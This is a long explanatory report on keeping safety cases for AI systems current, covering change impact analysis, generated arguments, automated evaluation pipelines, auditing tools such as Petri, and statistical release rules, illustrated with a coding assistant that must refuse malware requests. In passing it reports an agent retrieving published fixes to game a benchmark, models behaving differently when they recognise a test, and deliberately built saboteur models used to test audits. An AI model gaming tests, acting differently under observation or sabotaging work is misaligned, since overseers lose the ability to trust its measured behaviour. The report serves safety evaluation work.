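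The "No" entries under false positives are weaker evidence of accuracy than they appear. Cârlan and colleagues explain that the accurate approaches handle only very specific changes or particular types of system. They also rated the tools from publications, some of which gave little detail, and did not measure how many false alarms each tool raised. None of the six criteria covers missed items, so a tool that overlooked half of the stale evidence could still have rated well for accuracy.

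SANESAM, which Jaradat helped to develop, tries to reduce over-flagging by working out in advance how much change the safety case can absorb. It starts from a fault tree, a diagram of how individual failures combine to cause an accident, with a probability for each failure. For each failure, engineers find the smallest increase that would push the risk of the accident above its limit, and divide it by the current probability:

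sensitivity = (breaking probability − current probability) / current probability

The failure with the lowest value is the most sensitive. Engineers then choose the sensitive failures that are most likely to change, write a contract for each that states its permitted range, and attach the contracts to the argument. A later change needs attention if it breaks a contract.

For the coding assistant, suppose that 8 of the 9 failures were direct answers (0.40%) and 1 came through the code tool (0.05%). The limit is 1%, so either rate alone could rise by 0.55 percentage points before G2 failed. That increase is 1.4 times the current rate for direct answers and 11 times the rate for the tool, so direct answers are the more sensitive part. However, SANESAM needs the new failure probability after a change. An engineer may find this in a data sheet for a hardware component, but for a new system prompt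 they have to run the test again.

### Reuse, revise or recheck

More recent work gives the analysis a firmer mathematical basis. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025) labels each part of a safety case after a change as "reuse" if it still holds, "revise" if it does not, or "recheck" if the analysis is inconclusive.

The analysis goes through the argument twice. The first pass goes down the argument, updating the claims to refer to the new version and checking whether each step of reasoning is still complete. The second pass goes back up, checking the evidence and passing the labels to the claims above. Each claim gets the worst label among its sub-claims and the reasoning that joins them, with "revise" the worst and "reuse" the best.

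The downward pass can find a gap that fingerprints would miss. In one example, the top claim is that a device always reaches a safe state after an alarm, with a sub-claim for each of three alarms. A design change then adds a fourth alarm. The analysis searches the new design for alarms, finds four, and labels the step "revise", even if the evidence about the original three is still good. A coding assistant's safety case could have the same kind of gap if the assistant gains web access. The staleness algorithm would rerun the 2,000 old requests, and the assistant might pass them all, but the algorithm would not detect that the safety case has no claim about the web. A developer could close this gap by storing the list of tools with a rule that each one needs its own claim.

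The full method covers a product line, which is a family of products built from shared parts with different optional features. A line with *n* features can have up to 2ⁿ products, too many to analyse one at a time. Murphy and colleagues attach a formula to each part of the argument to specify which products it applies to. For each claim, the analysis then gives every product one of the three labels. Murphy and colleagues prove that each product gets the same labels as it would if analysed separately.

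A test of the method used a family of drug infusion pumps with 20 valid configurations. The update changed the display to show past infusions and added an optional feature for programming the infusion rate, with an alarm for unsafe rates. Existing pumps without a display kept all their assurance. For existing pumps with a display, the analysis marked one kind of evidence for rechecking: the results of an automated search through the pump's possible behaviours. Pumps with the new feature needed a revised argument, because no claim covered the new alarm. A company could therefore release the update to some customers while its engineers worked on the safety case for the others. Similarly, a coding assistant with two models, three system prompts and optional web access has 12 configurations, and editing one prompt affects only four of them.

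These guarantees depend on how engineers wrote the argument. The method can analyse a step that came from a formal template, but it marks any step written by hand as "recheck", along with everything beneath it. It also marks evidence as "recheck" unless there is a way to work out whether the evidence still holds after the change. For a language model, the obvious way is to repeat the test, which Murphy and colleagues count as the worst case of their analysis. They also assume that claims which don't mention the system's design never go stale. They wrote the pump argument themselves and it was only partial, and they say that the method still needs trials with engineers in industry. Even so, their proofs are an advance on an earlier method by Kokaly and colleagues, which uses the same labels and finds everything affected but also raises false alarms.

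### How engineers did it in practice

Research tools are a poor guide to what companies do. de la Vara, Borg and colleagues (2014), in *Survey on Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis in Practice*, collected 97 valid responses from people in 28 countries who had analysed how changes affect safety evidence, most often in aerospace, cars and railways. They recruited respondents mainly through LinkedIn groups, mailing lists and personal contacts. The survey closed in January 2014, so its figures are old and don't cover AI developers.

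Automation was low, with 56% of those who answered working out the consequences of a change to a safety case entirely by hand, reading documents and asking colleagues. For changes to source code, 32% did so. Respondents named 98 different tools, but in-house software, Word and Excel were common, and no commercial impact-analysis tool covered every type of evidence. Insufficient tool support was the most frequent of 13 difficulties, and half of the respondents had it in most or all of their projects.

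Better tools might not be enough, however. The level of automation had little or no correlation with how often people had difficulties. When de la Vara and colleagues asked what would help, 67% of those who replied mentioned information, such as better links between documents, clearer guidance and training, while 36% mentioned tools. The staleness algorithm also depends on information, since it can only follow links that somebody has entered correctly.

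The survey also suggests that some safety cases were going out of date. About 29% of respondents said that changes to the evidence never affected the safety case, or did so in only a few projects. De la Vara and colleagues suspect that many practitioners were not managing the effects of such changes properly, though the changes may have been harmless, or engineers may have made them before writing the safety case.

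### When the world changes and the system does not

A fingerprint shows only whether a file has changed, so every fingerprint in the coding assistant still matches if the users change or attackers publish a new jailbreak.

In the survey, the worst-supported type of evidence was the description of assumptions and operating conditions. Of the respondents, 68% analysed changes to it entirely by hand, and nobody had a fully automatic method. De la Vara and colleagues find this worrying and point to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its guidance software reused code from Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster, and a number grew too large for the old code to convert. Checking a fingerprint of that code would not have revealed the problem, because the code matched the version that had flown safely for years.

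Developers can let the algorithm track some outside facts by recording them in files. If the safety case refers to a file listing the countries and customer groups that have access, then opening the product to a new country changes the file, and the pipeline marks the review of user traffic as suspect. This works only for changes that the developer makes or hears about. For other changes, the pipeline relies on the record's expiry date, which should depend on how quickly the relevant facts are likely to change. The proof about the output filter may not need an expiry date, whereas a review of user traffic might last three months. These dates are guesses, so evidence can go stale before it expires, for example if the users change the day after the review.

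## Generating arguments from models and patterns

After change impact analysis marks a claim as unsupported, an engineer still has to repair the argument, and may update a test result but forget a sentence that quotes it. A program can instead generate the argument from sources that engineers maintain, such as a design model, a list of tools and the test results, and rebuild the affected part after each change. Programmers similarly edit source code and recompile it rather than editing the compiled program.

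### Patterns and instantiation tables

An argument pattern is a template for part of a safety case, with fixed reasoning and gaps for the details of a particular system. Engineers derive patterns from earlier successful cases, according to *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (2024). Instantiating a pattern means filling its gaps with actual values. GSN authors write the gaps in curly brackets and can mark a branch as optional or repeatable. For the coding assistant, part of a pattern could look like this.

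```
goal: The assistant complies with fewer than {limit} of
      harmful requests.
strategy: Argue separately for each tool the assistant can use.
for each {tool}:
  goal: With {tool} available, the assistant complies with fewer
        than {limit} of the requests in {test set}.
  solution: {result}
```

An instantiation table supplies the values.

| Tool | Limit | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
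| Code tool | 1% | malware-requests 3.2 | 9 of 2,000 |
| Web access | 1% | malware-web 1.0 | 3 of 500 |

The program uses the web access row to write the goal "With web access available, the assistant complies with fewer than 1% of the requests in malware-web 1.0" and attaches the result. If the pipeline fills the first column from the assistant's configuration file, any new tool adds a row, and a missing test set appears as an empty cell. The staleness algorithm could not detect missing test sets.

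Programs differ in how they handle an empty cell. *Safety Case Patterns* (Denney and Pai, 2015) describes an algorithm for AdvoCATE, the safety-case tool that Denney and Pai develop at NASA's Ames Research Center. Each gap has a type that restricts its values, and each row of the table can specify where its branch joins the argument. The program goes through the rows, adding a node for each value and copying the fixed text between nodes, but it leaves out any node for which the table has no value. If web access had no test set, the generated argument could lack the goal about it, and a reader might not notice. Denney and Pai also mention keeping such nodes and marking them as unfilled, which would be safer in a pipeline that decides on releases.

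They also sketch a proof that a table which fits the pattern always produces a correctly structured argument, though the proof does not cover whether the reasoning is sound or the table is complete. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) warns that the argument can lose important evidence when nobody maintains the table properly.

### Calling tools for evidence

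Somebody still has to run the tests and enter the results, unless the program that builds the argument can also call the testing tools. Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, tried this on an automated valet parking system. The driver leaves the car in a drop-off zone, and the car drives itself to a free space. The main safety requirement is that the car must not collide with a pedestrian while moving.

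The top goal in their pattern, G1, is that the parking system is safe. Its three sub-goals cover the requirements (G2), the safety of each component (G3), and the safety of the whole system (G4). The components are a machine-learning object detector, a route planner, and a controller that includes the emergency brake.

Sorokin and colleagues rewrote the pattern in Datalog, a simple logic language, with a rule for each goal that has sub-goals. Under the rule for G2, the goal essentially holds if the requirements are valid (G6) and have a formal version (G7). Rules also list inputs and outputs, so the formal requirements from G2 become inputs to the checks under G3 and G4.

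The Evidential Tool Bus then tries to establish G1 by working down through the rules. When it reaches a goal that needs evidence, it calls a tool through a wrapper, a short program that starts the tool and stores its output. The run ends with either a complete set of claims or a pointer to the step that failed. The tools can run on different companies' computers, which helps when different suppliers make parts of the car.

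When the requirements change, the Evidential Tool Bus always reruns G1, G2, G6 and G7. It reruns G3, G4 and the goals for the three components only if the earlier reruns changed something they depend on. Correcting the wording without changing the formal requirements would therefore not trigger new component checks. The published list of affected goals omits the three system-level checks under G4, including simulation testing, although their rules also take the formal requirements as input. This may only be a slip in the text, but if the software also skipped these checks, the safety case would rely on old simulations to support a new requirement.

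The trial showed that the method can turn a pattern into a working sequence and record a tool's output as evidence. Sorokin and colleagues connected only one tool, OpenSBT, which searches simulated scenarios for ones where the car fails. They wrote the rules by hand and found this manageable for a simple workflow, but a full safety case would need many more rules. They have not yet automated the translation from GSN to Datalog, and they report no figures for time saved.

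They also did not show that individual claims were valid, for example that OpenSBT had found every failing scenario. More basically, the paper's wrapper code records the testing claim as soon as OpenSBT finishes, without checking how many failures the search found. It also reads the car's permitted operating conditions from the file that should contain the formal requirements. The code may be a simplified illustration, but a real wrapper with these faults could record a failed test as support for a safety claim. For the coding assistant, the wrapper would have to compare the failure count with the 1% limit before recording anything.

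### Deriving the argument from a design model

Where engineers have a formal model of the design, a program can derive much of the argument from it. *Resolute* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2014) does this for the security of a drone. The paper describes the drone's components and connections in AADL, a standard language for modelling embedded systems, and gives rules for justifying claims. One claim is that, apart from sensor data, the motor controller receives only messages that have passed through a decryption component. The rule for this claim checks every connection into the controller, then every connection into the components that feed it, and so on back to the decryption component. If the proof succeeds, the Resolute tool presents it as the assurance case.

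In one version of the model, a safety controller could send the drone messages that bypassed decryption. The proof failed, although the claims and rules were the same as in the version that passed, and Resolute identified the connection responsible. When Gacek and colleagues moved to the drone's full model, which had seven times as many software components, they had to change very few rules. The biggest change was to handle loops in the data flow, which their original rules could not.

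A similar rule for the coding assistant could require every path from the model to the user to pass through the output filter. If an engineer let the code tool send its output straight to the user, the proof would fail at that connection.

Resolute's example concerns what can reach what, but other safety claims involve chance. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) uses PRISM for these claims. PRISM is a program that calculates the probability of events in a model of a system's possible states. The paper's example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. A safety controller slows the robot when radiation reaches a warning level and halts it at a critical level. In the model, the robot has a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone on each move and an 8% chance of finding warning-level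 radiation at each new location. Engineers write properties for PRISM to check, such as the probability that the mission succeeds or whether the robot always stays still in emergency mode.

Their plugin, PRISM2GSN, starts whenever an engineer saves the properties file. It runs PRISM, extracts the results and writes a GSN argument that AdvoCATE can open. The top goal is that the properties hold. Each property gets its own sub-goal, with the formula as context and PRISM's result as the solution. This removes the risk that someone copies a probability wrongly or forgets to update it. But the plugin starts only when the properties file is saved. If an engineer raised the 1% chance to 2% in the model file, the old results would stay in the argument until someone saved the properties file again.

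Abeywickrama and colleagues also designed a set of labels for the state of each goal:

- "DeferredEvidence" marks a goal whose evidence is missing or has to wait until the robot is in operation.
- "Reopened" marks a goal after a monitor detects a broken assumption or a confidence score falls too low.
- "EvidenceProvided" marks a goal that engineers have closed again with new evidence.

A goal can also carry an estimate of what it would take to renew its evidence, so that engineers can decide what to redo first. The team has built only the design-time phase, and engineers type the labels into the argument after the plugin generates it. The monitors that would reopen goals and the process that would close them are future work. Engineers also have to link results from RoboChart by hand. The team used RoboChart, a language for modelling robot software, with a separate checker to show, for instance,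 that the safety controller never gets stuck. The paper leaves open what happens to a goal when PRISM returns "false", and whether labels typed by hand survive the next regeneration.

### Use in aviation and defence

AdvoCATE has had more practical use. Denney and Pai (2018) report in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* that they and their colleagues used it in real projects on unmanned aircraft. In one example from their 2015 work, the safety case for the Swift aircraft contained an informal claim about the code that controls its ailerons. Engineers answered a series of prompts to fill in a pattern, and this replaced the claim with a formal requirement and a link to the tool that would verify it. They still had to enter some details by hand, such as the requirement's identifier. Denney and Pai hypothesize that automation will save time and prevent badly formed arguments.

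The largest effort came from DARPA, the US military's research agency, whose Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS) programme aimed to speed up the approval of military software. DARPA's *Automated Rapid Certification Of Software* attributes some of the delay to evaluating a component again in every system that uses it. ARCOS divided the work into generating evidence, organising it and building the assurance case. In *DesCert*, Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) worked on generating evidence for new software, using a drone's fail-safe module as a test case, and built a workflow tool that tracks the evidence as the design changes. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how another ARCOS project, CLARISSA, translates the statements in an assurance case into logical rules so that a program can analyse their meaning. Vanderbilt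 University's *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open* announced a public portal where many of the programme's tools are now available.

Lockheed Martin has taken this kind of technology into production. Its ArcCert software, which began under DARPA, runs alongside the company's aircraft software pipelines and builds assurance cases as evidence arrives. Traub reports in *Transitioning Assurance Case Technology to Production* that pilot users spent less time and effort preparing for certification. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because he works for Lockheed Martin and gives no figures.

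### Errors that regeneration repeats

Regenerating an argument keeps it consistent with its sources, including any mistakes in them. One of the robot's properties is meant to guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers caution mode. The published formula instead requires that the robot is certain, at some point, to be in caution mode while radiation is at the warning level. According to the model's figures, the robot has less than a 30% chance of meeting such radiation in its four moves, so the formula is false even if the safety controller works perfectly. PRISM2GSN would copy this mismatch between the formula and its intended meaning into every new version of the argument.

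The coding assistant's pattern is flawed too, because it has no goal stating that the test sets are representative of real requests (G3 in the original safety case). If the developer used this pattern for ten products, all ten safety cases would have the same gap, however often the pipeline rebuilt them.

On the other hand, a single correction to the pattern would fix all ten. Denney and Pai also argue that reviewers can look for fallacies in a small pattern instead of in the much larger argument it produces. This is probably the best reason to use patterns, provided that experts do review them. Gacek and colleagues likewise leave the quality of the rules to expert review, since Resolute can check only that an argument follows from them.

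### Language models have no specification to start from

Large language models lack the kind of formal model that Resolute and PRISM need. The valet parking system's object detector has a milder version of this problem. Sorokin and colleagues say that nobody can know how such a component will behave for every possible input, so their pattern supports the detector's safety with claims about its training data, the model, its verification and checks during operation. Abeywickrama and colleagues leave learning components for future work.

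For the coding assistant, a program could generate the part of the safety case that covers the ordinary software around the language model and insert test results into the rest. But there is no exact definition of a harmful request that a program could check in every case, and no usable model that predicts the assistant's answers from its weights and system prompt.

A developer could still give PRISM a rough model based on measurements. Suppose the language model writes malware in response to 3% of harmful requests, and the filter misses 15% of that malware. The assistant then complies with 0.03 × 0.15 = 0.45% of harmful requests. If a user makes ten attempts, and each has the same independent chance of success, the probability of at least one success is

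1 − (1 − 0.0045)¹⁰ ≈ 4.4%

A real attacker would learn from each refusal, so the attempts would not be independent and the true figure could be much higher. Both inputs also come from tests of one version, so if the system prompt changes, the developer has to measure them again before regenerating the argument.

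## Running safety evaluations automatically

A regenerated argument still needs fresh evidence. An evaluation is a repeatable test of an AI system's behaviour or capability. It can be a pipeline job when software can run the test, grade the answers and record the results as evidence without an engineer.

### From a test to a pipeline job

A job starts with a trigger, such as a stale mark from the change impact analysis, a timer or a release request. The pipeline then freezes the inputs by copying the test set, prompt, configuration and grader instructions and fingerprinting each, so that nobody can alter them during the run.

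*Inspect*, an open-source framework, can handle most of the remaining work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, develops it with the nonprofit Meridian Labs. Inspect includes more than 200 ready-made evaluations. An Inspect task combines a dataset of test items, a solver that answers each item, and a scorer that judges the answers. The coding assistant's main test might look like this.

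```
@task(light=True)
def malware_requests():
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("malware-requests-3.2.json"),
        solver=coding_assistant(),
        scorer=complied(),
        sandbox="docker",
    )
```

The developer has to write `coding_assistant()`, which passes each request through the same prompt, tools and filter that users get. Inspect's simplest built-in solver calls the language model directly, which would skip the filter. By the estimate in the previous section, the assistant would then seem to comply with about 3% of requests instead of 0.45%. The developer also writes the scorer, `complied()`, and should choose its grader explicitly, because Inspect's standard model-graded scorers use the model under test to grade its own answers unless the developer names another model.

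Because the assistant may write and run malware during the test, the job needs a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the code away from other machines. Inspect supports Docker containers, Kubernetes clusters and several other kinds of sandbox. Its developers were still tightening this isolation in October 2026, according to the institute's *Changelog* (2026). Docker sandboxes began to block writable folders on the host machine by default, and a later fix stopped commands from bypassing transcript recording.

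Inspect writes each run to a log that contains the requests, answers and scores. The institute's *inspect_ai.log* also documents fields for the model's name and settings, the test set's name and location, the software package versions, and the exact version of the evaluation code, with a warning if there were uncommitted changes. The log has no field for a fingerprint of the test set's contents or the model's weights, so the pipeline has to add these when it turns the log into an evidence record. It should sign the record straight away, because people can edit logs. Inspect's function for correcting a score keeps the old value alongside the editor's name and reason, but a dishonest editor can change the log without using it.

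An Inspect log can be marked "success" even when answers are missing. By default, Inspect stops at the first error, but engineers can choose to tolerate some. If they allow errors in 10% of items, a run of 2,000 could finish with 200 answers missing. Nine failures among the other 1,800 would be a failure rate of 0.5%, but 11 more among the missing answers would break the 1% limit. The release gate should therefore check both the log's status and how many items the grader scored.

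Inspect can also run many tasks as a set, retry those that fail and reuse the answers it already has. The institute's *Eval Sets* explains that rerunning a completed set in the same log directory does nothing. Each version of the assistant therefore needs its own directory, or the pipeline might reuse the previous version's results.

### What to run, and how often

Running every test after every edit would be slow and expensive, so developers can divide the tests into tiers, as in this example for the coding assistant.

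| When | What runs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every change | Structural checks on the safety case, the proof about the filter, 100 of the 2,000 requests | Small regressions, failures that take several turns |
| Every night | All 2,000 requests several times, tasks that use the code tool, a recheck of the grader | Attacks that nobody has put in the test set |
| Before a release | The nightly suite, unseen test items, an automated audit, two weeks of human red-teaming | Rare failures, attacks invented later, changes in users |

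The first tier mainly catches large faults, such as a disconnected filter. If an edit raised failures from 9 to 31 in 2,000 requests, a random sample of 100 of those requests would contain no failures about one time in five. The nightly run is much more sensitive, but when it fails after a day with ten edits, the engineers have to find out which edit caused the failure.

In Inspect, an engineer can label a task as "light", as in the code above, and have the pipeline select only those tasks. Anthropic at first relied on feedback from staff and users to evaluate its programming tool, Claude Code. It then added tests of narrow qualities such as concision, and later of more complex behaviour such as over-engineering.

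Much of the cost comes from testing agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents 60,000 times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, and used 25.58 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). That is about 426,000 tokens per attempt, or 213 million for one pass through the 500 problems. They report no prices, but at an assumed $2 per million tokens, one pass would cost about $430 and ten passes $4,300. A run of the 2,000 malware requests might use only 3 million tokens, if each request and answer came to 1,500. This difference gives developers a reason to run single requests on every change and long agent tasks overnight.

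### Why the same test gives different results

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, and in a long task one early difference can change the rest of the run. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, includes an expense-reimbursement task on which one Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

A model's refusals can also vary between runs. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small models, 20 times each, with different random seeds and temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of words is). A second model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. Some changes were only between refusal and partial compliance, and the variation was much greater for copyright requests than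 for hacking requests. Larger models may also vary less. Even so, a single answer is weak evidence of how a model responds to a request.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make results repeatable. Bjarnason and colleagues ran one agent ten times at temperature zero, and its success rate on the 500 problems ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Small rounding differences in the hardware and the way servers group requests can change an answer. Testing at zero can also misrepresent the product as it is used. Another agent solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, so a developer who tested for dangerous abilities at zero could badly underestimate them.

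The remedy is to test at the released settings and repeat the run. Larsen suggests one answer per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at high ones. Repeats also give information about an attacker who keeps trying. If the assistant complied with a request in *c* of *m* runs, the chance that *k* of those runs, picked at random, include at least one compliance is

1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

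where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *m*. For a request with 2 compliances in 10 runs, a single run has a 20% chance of revealing the problem, while five runs have a 78% chance. How many runs a release decision needs is a statistical question for the next section.

A supplier can also change a rented model without changing its name, so the developer should ask for a dated version where one exists, as well as sending the fixed daily requests. Some services also pass a refused request to a different model. Inspect records these fallbacks, and a safety test has to count them separately so that one model's answers aren't attributed to another.

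Tools and networks fail as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure trouble. The 23 missing problems could move a score by up to 4.6 percentage points. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* shows that computing resources also affect scores. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, and ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) reports a gap of 6 points between the smallest and largest. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra capacity mostly prevented spurious crashes. Beyond that, it helped agents solve problems they had failed before.

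Technical failures in safety tests often make a model look safer than it is. A crashed code tool can look like a refusal, and an agent short of memory can look less capable than it is. The pipeline should hold resources constant across runs, record errors separately from refusals, and rerun the affected items. However, the UK AI Security Institute warns in *Handling Errors* that if certain kinds of input trigger a bug more often, retries give those inputs extra chances to succeed. It advises comparing the results of retried items with the rest.

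Teams should also pin the version of their testing software. Inspect had at least 11 releases in October 2026. One fixed two scorers that gave full marks when the correct answer became empty after clean-up. Another changed the order of text and images in some prompts, which could shift baselines, according to its release notes. When upgrading, teams should run the old and new versions on the same system so that they don't mistake the effects of the update for a change in the assistant.

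### Keeping the grader honest

When the grader is a language model, updating it can also change the score. Larsen compared two graders, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, using identical instructions. On answers from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the Llama grader gave more than one label to 32% of the requests, and the Claude grader did so for 27.3%.

The two graders agreed on 89.1% of the answers they both judged, partly because most of the answers were refusals, which makes chance agreement likely. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. These figures imply that two graders who assigned labels at random, in the same proportions, would have agreed about 71% of the time. Refusals were even more common for the coding assistant, so a grader that always answered "refused" would be right about 1,991 of the 2,000 answers.

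The developer therefore needs a fixed set of human-labelled answers that includes many real compliances. The safety case already has 300 human-judged answers to support the claim about the grader (G6). If half of these were compliances, the team could separately measure how many compliances the grader misses and how many refusals it wrongly flags.

To replace judge 1.4 with judge 1.5, the team first runs both on the labelled answers, and then on the stored answers from the last evaluation. If judge 1.5 counts 14 failures in the stored answers where judge 1.4 counted 9, the difference comes from the judges, because the answers are identical. People can read the answers on which the judges disagree and decide which judge was right. If the team adopts judge 1.5, it should also use that judge's count for the previous version. Otherwise, a new version with 14 failures would seem worse than the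 previous one, even though judge 1.5 found 14 failures in both.

After a change like the edit about complete code, people also need to label some new answers so that the labelled set reflects how the assistant now answers. The nightly recheck is still worthwhile for a rented grader, because the supplier may change it without notice.

### When a fixed test set wears out

A test set becomes less informative as people use it. Its items may end up in a model's training data, especially if they are public. Developers can also spoil a private set without meaning to, by fixing the specific failures they see after each run. Eventually the model may refuse every harmful request in the set but still comply with slightly different ones.

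An agent with web access can find the answers during the test. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, audited transcripts from SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming problems. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out in 63% of the problems it solved. After Cursor hid the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The restrictions may also have blocked legitimate help such as documentation, so cheating may not explain the whole drop. Cursor also has a commercial interest in these comparisons, although its own model's score fell more than its competitor's.

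When answers to an ability test leak, they make a model look more capable, and potentially more dangerous, than it is. Leaked requests from a refusal test make the model look safer than it is, which is the worse error for a safety case.

Held-out items give some protection. The developer could keep 500 of the malware requests away from everyone who works on the assistant, and use them only before a release. If the assistant complied with 3 of the 1,500 visible requests (0.2%) and 7 of the 500 hidden ones (1.4%), the visible score would be misleading. Hidden items also become less useful over time, because each release decision reveals something about them. The developer has to replace some regularly, ideally with requests based on recent attacks. It should run both the old and new items on one version of the assistant, to tell whether a change in the score came from the assistant or from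 harder requests.

### Automated auditing tools

Writing new scenarios by hand is slow, so several tools now use language models to do it. The best known is Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), which Anthropic open-sourced in October 2025. A person writes a short seed instruction describing what to explore. An "auditor" model then plays the user, simulates tools and holds a multi-turn conversation with the model under test. The auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A "judge" model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests, and passes the worst examples to people for review.

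Anthropic piloted Petri with 111 seed instructions on 14 models. It has since used Petri when assessing every new Claude model, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make the conversations more realistic, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. With version 3.0, Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs so that the project would be independent of any AI developer.

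Bloom starts from a description of a behaviour, such as "the model validates a user's fantastical beliefs", instead of a list of scenarios. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, it uses the description to generate seed instructions and scoring criteria, then runs them through Petri. The judge scores the behaviour from 1 to 10 and gives separate scores for how realistic the scenario was and whether the target seemed aware of the test. Bloom measures one behaviour in more depth than Petri, which suits a broad search.

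An add-on called Dish tests a model as part of a product rather than on its own. According to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*, the target runs inside its real scaffold in a Docker sandbox, and the scaffold, not the auditor, supplies the system prompt and tools. This is a clear improvement for the coding assistant, because its safety case covers the released configuration.

The evidence on how much automated audits catch is mixed. Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on two harmless models and three that it had made into saboteurs that did not hide their sabotage. A human auditor using the tools picked out the three saboteurs with more than 97% confidence, while the automated auditing agent on its own found only one. Five models is a small sample, and a model that tried to conceal its sabotage would presumably be harder to catch. The result is a good reason to keep a person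 involved in pre-release audits.

The judge is another weak point. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Petri's judges often share an underlying model with the target and may inherit its biases, such as by penalising ambiguous answers too heavily. Developers can check a judge against human labels.

Audit scores are also hard to use as a release gate because the auditor writes a new conversation each time. A score may get worse only because the new conversations were better at eliciting failures, and an audit that finds no failures may not have tested the situations where they occur. Audits are better used to find failures, which can be added to the fixed test set once a person has confirmed them.

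### What still needs people

Automation works best when a failure shows up quickly in a transcript and people agree on what counts as one. Compliance with malware requests roughly meets both conditions. It is harder to judge whether the assistant's code would help an attacker, since a program that looks dangerous may not run, and one that looks harmless may supply the one step the attacker lacked. A sandbox can show whether the program runs, but a specialist usually has to assess how much it helps.

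Some harms develop over months, such as a programmer gradually ceasing to check the assistant's work. Simulated users cannot reliably reproduce this, so studying it takes real users and time. Other harms are too rare to measure by testing. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the yearly chance of a catastrophe must stay below one in ten million. No feasible number of test runs could establish that directly, so a developer has to argue for it from the system's capabilities and the safeguards around it.

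Checking G3, the claim that the test requests are representative of real ones, also requires people. A program can compare the wording of two sets of requests, but a person has to decide which differences matter. No test suite can include real requests from people who haven't used the system yet.

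## Statistical tests for deciding whether a new version may be released

When the coding assistant's failures rose from 9 to 31 in 2,000 requests, the release decision was easy because the new rate, 1.55%, was well above the 1% limit. If failures had risen only to 13, the rate would have been 0.65%, which is under the limit, and the increase might have been due to chance. The release gate then has to test separately whether the new version's true failure rate is below 1% and whether it exceeds the old version's by more than some margin, such as 0.5 percentage points. A version can pass either test and fail the other. An increase from 0.1% to 0.8% stays under the limit but exceeds the margin, while a version that fails 1.2% of the time is over the limit even if the previous version was just as bad.

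### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Many regression tests assume that nothing has got worse and raise an alarm only if the results would be unlikely under that assumption. Suppose a team sends 200 harmful requests to each version, and the old version complies with one and the new version with four. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.19, meaning that two equally safe versions would produce a split at least this bad 19% of the time. The team reports no significant difference and releases a version whose measured failure rate is 2%, twice the 1% limit. With only 20 requests per version, a worse version would be even more likely to pass.

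Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) compare three release rules in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. Let *D* be the measured change in a score where higher is better, *ε* the largest drop the developer will tolerate, and *σ* the standard error, which measures how much *D* varies by chance.

- Point estimate: release if *D* ≥ −*ε*.
- No detected harm: release if *D* + 1.645*σ* ≥ −*ε*.
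- Non-inferiority: release if *D* − 1.645*σ* ≥ −*ε*.

Greater uncertainty makes the no-detected-harm rule easier to pass and the non-inferiority rule harder. For example, with a true drop of 0.20, a tolerance of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.10, a version passes the no-detected-harm rule 56% of the time and the non-inferiority rule less than 0.1% of the time.

Zhang and his co-authors also simulated an update tested on 32 categories with 512 examples each, where one category had dropped by slightly more than the tolerance. The update passed the point-estimate rule in 41% of trials, the no-detected-harm rule in 99.7%, and an exact non-inferiority test in 2.6%. The drop exceeded the tolerance by too little for any test of this size to detect reliably, which is a good reason to require evidence of safety rather than wait for evidence of harm.

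*AgentAssay* (2026) describes regression testing for AI agents. It starts from the assumption that there is no regression, and declares one only when the drop is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. This is sensible for alerting engineers, who would otherwise get many trivial warnings, but as a release rule it would let through any regression that the test was too small to detect.

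### Is the failure rate below the limit?

The simplest case is a test with no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

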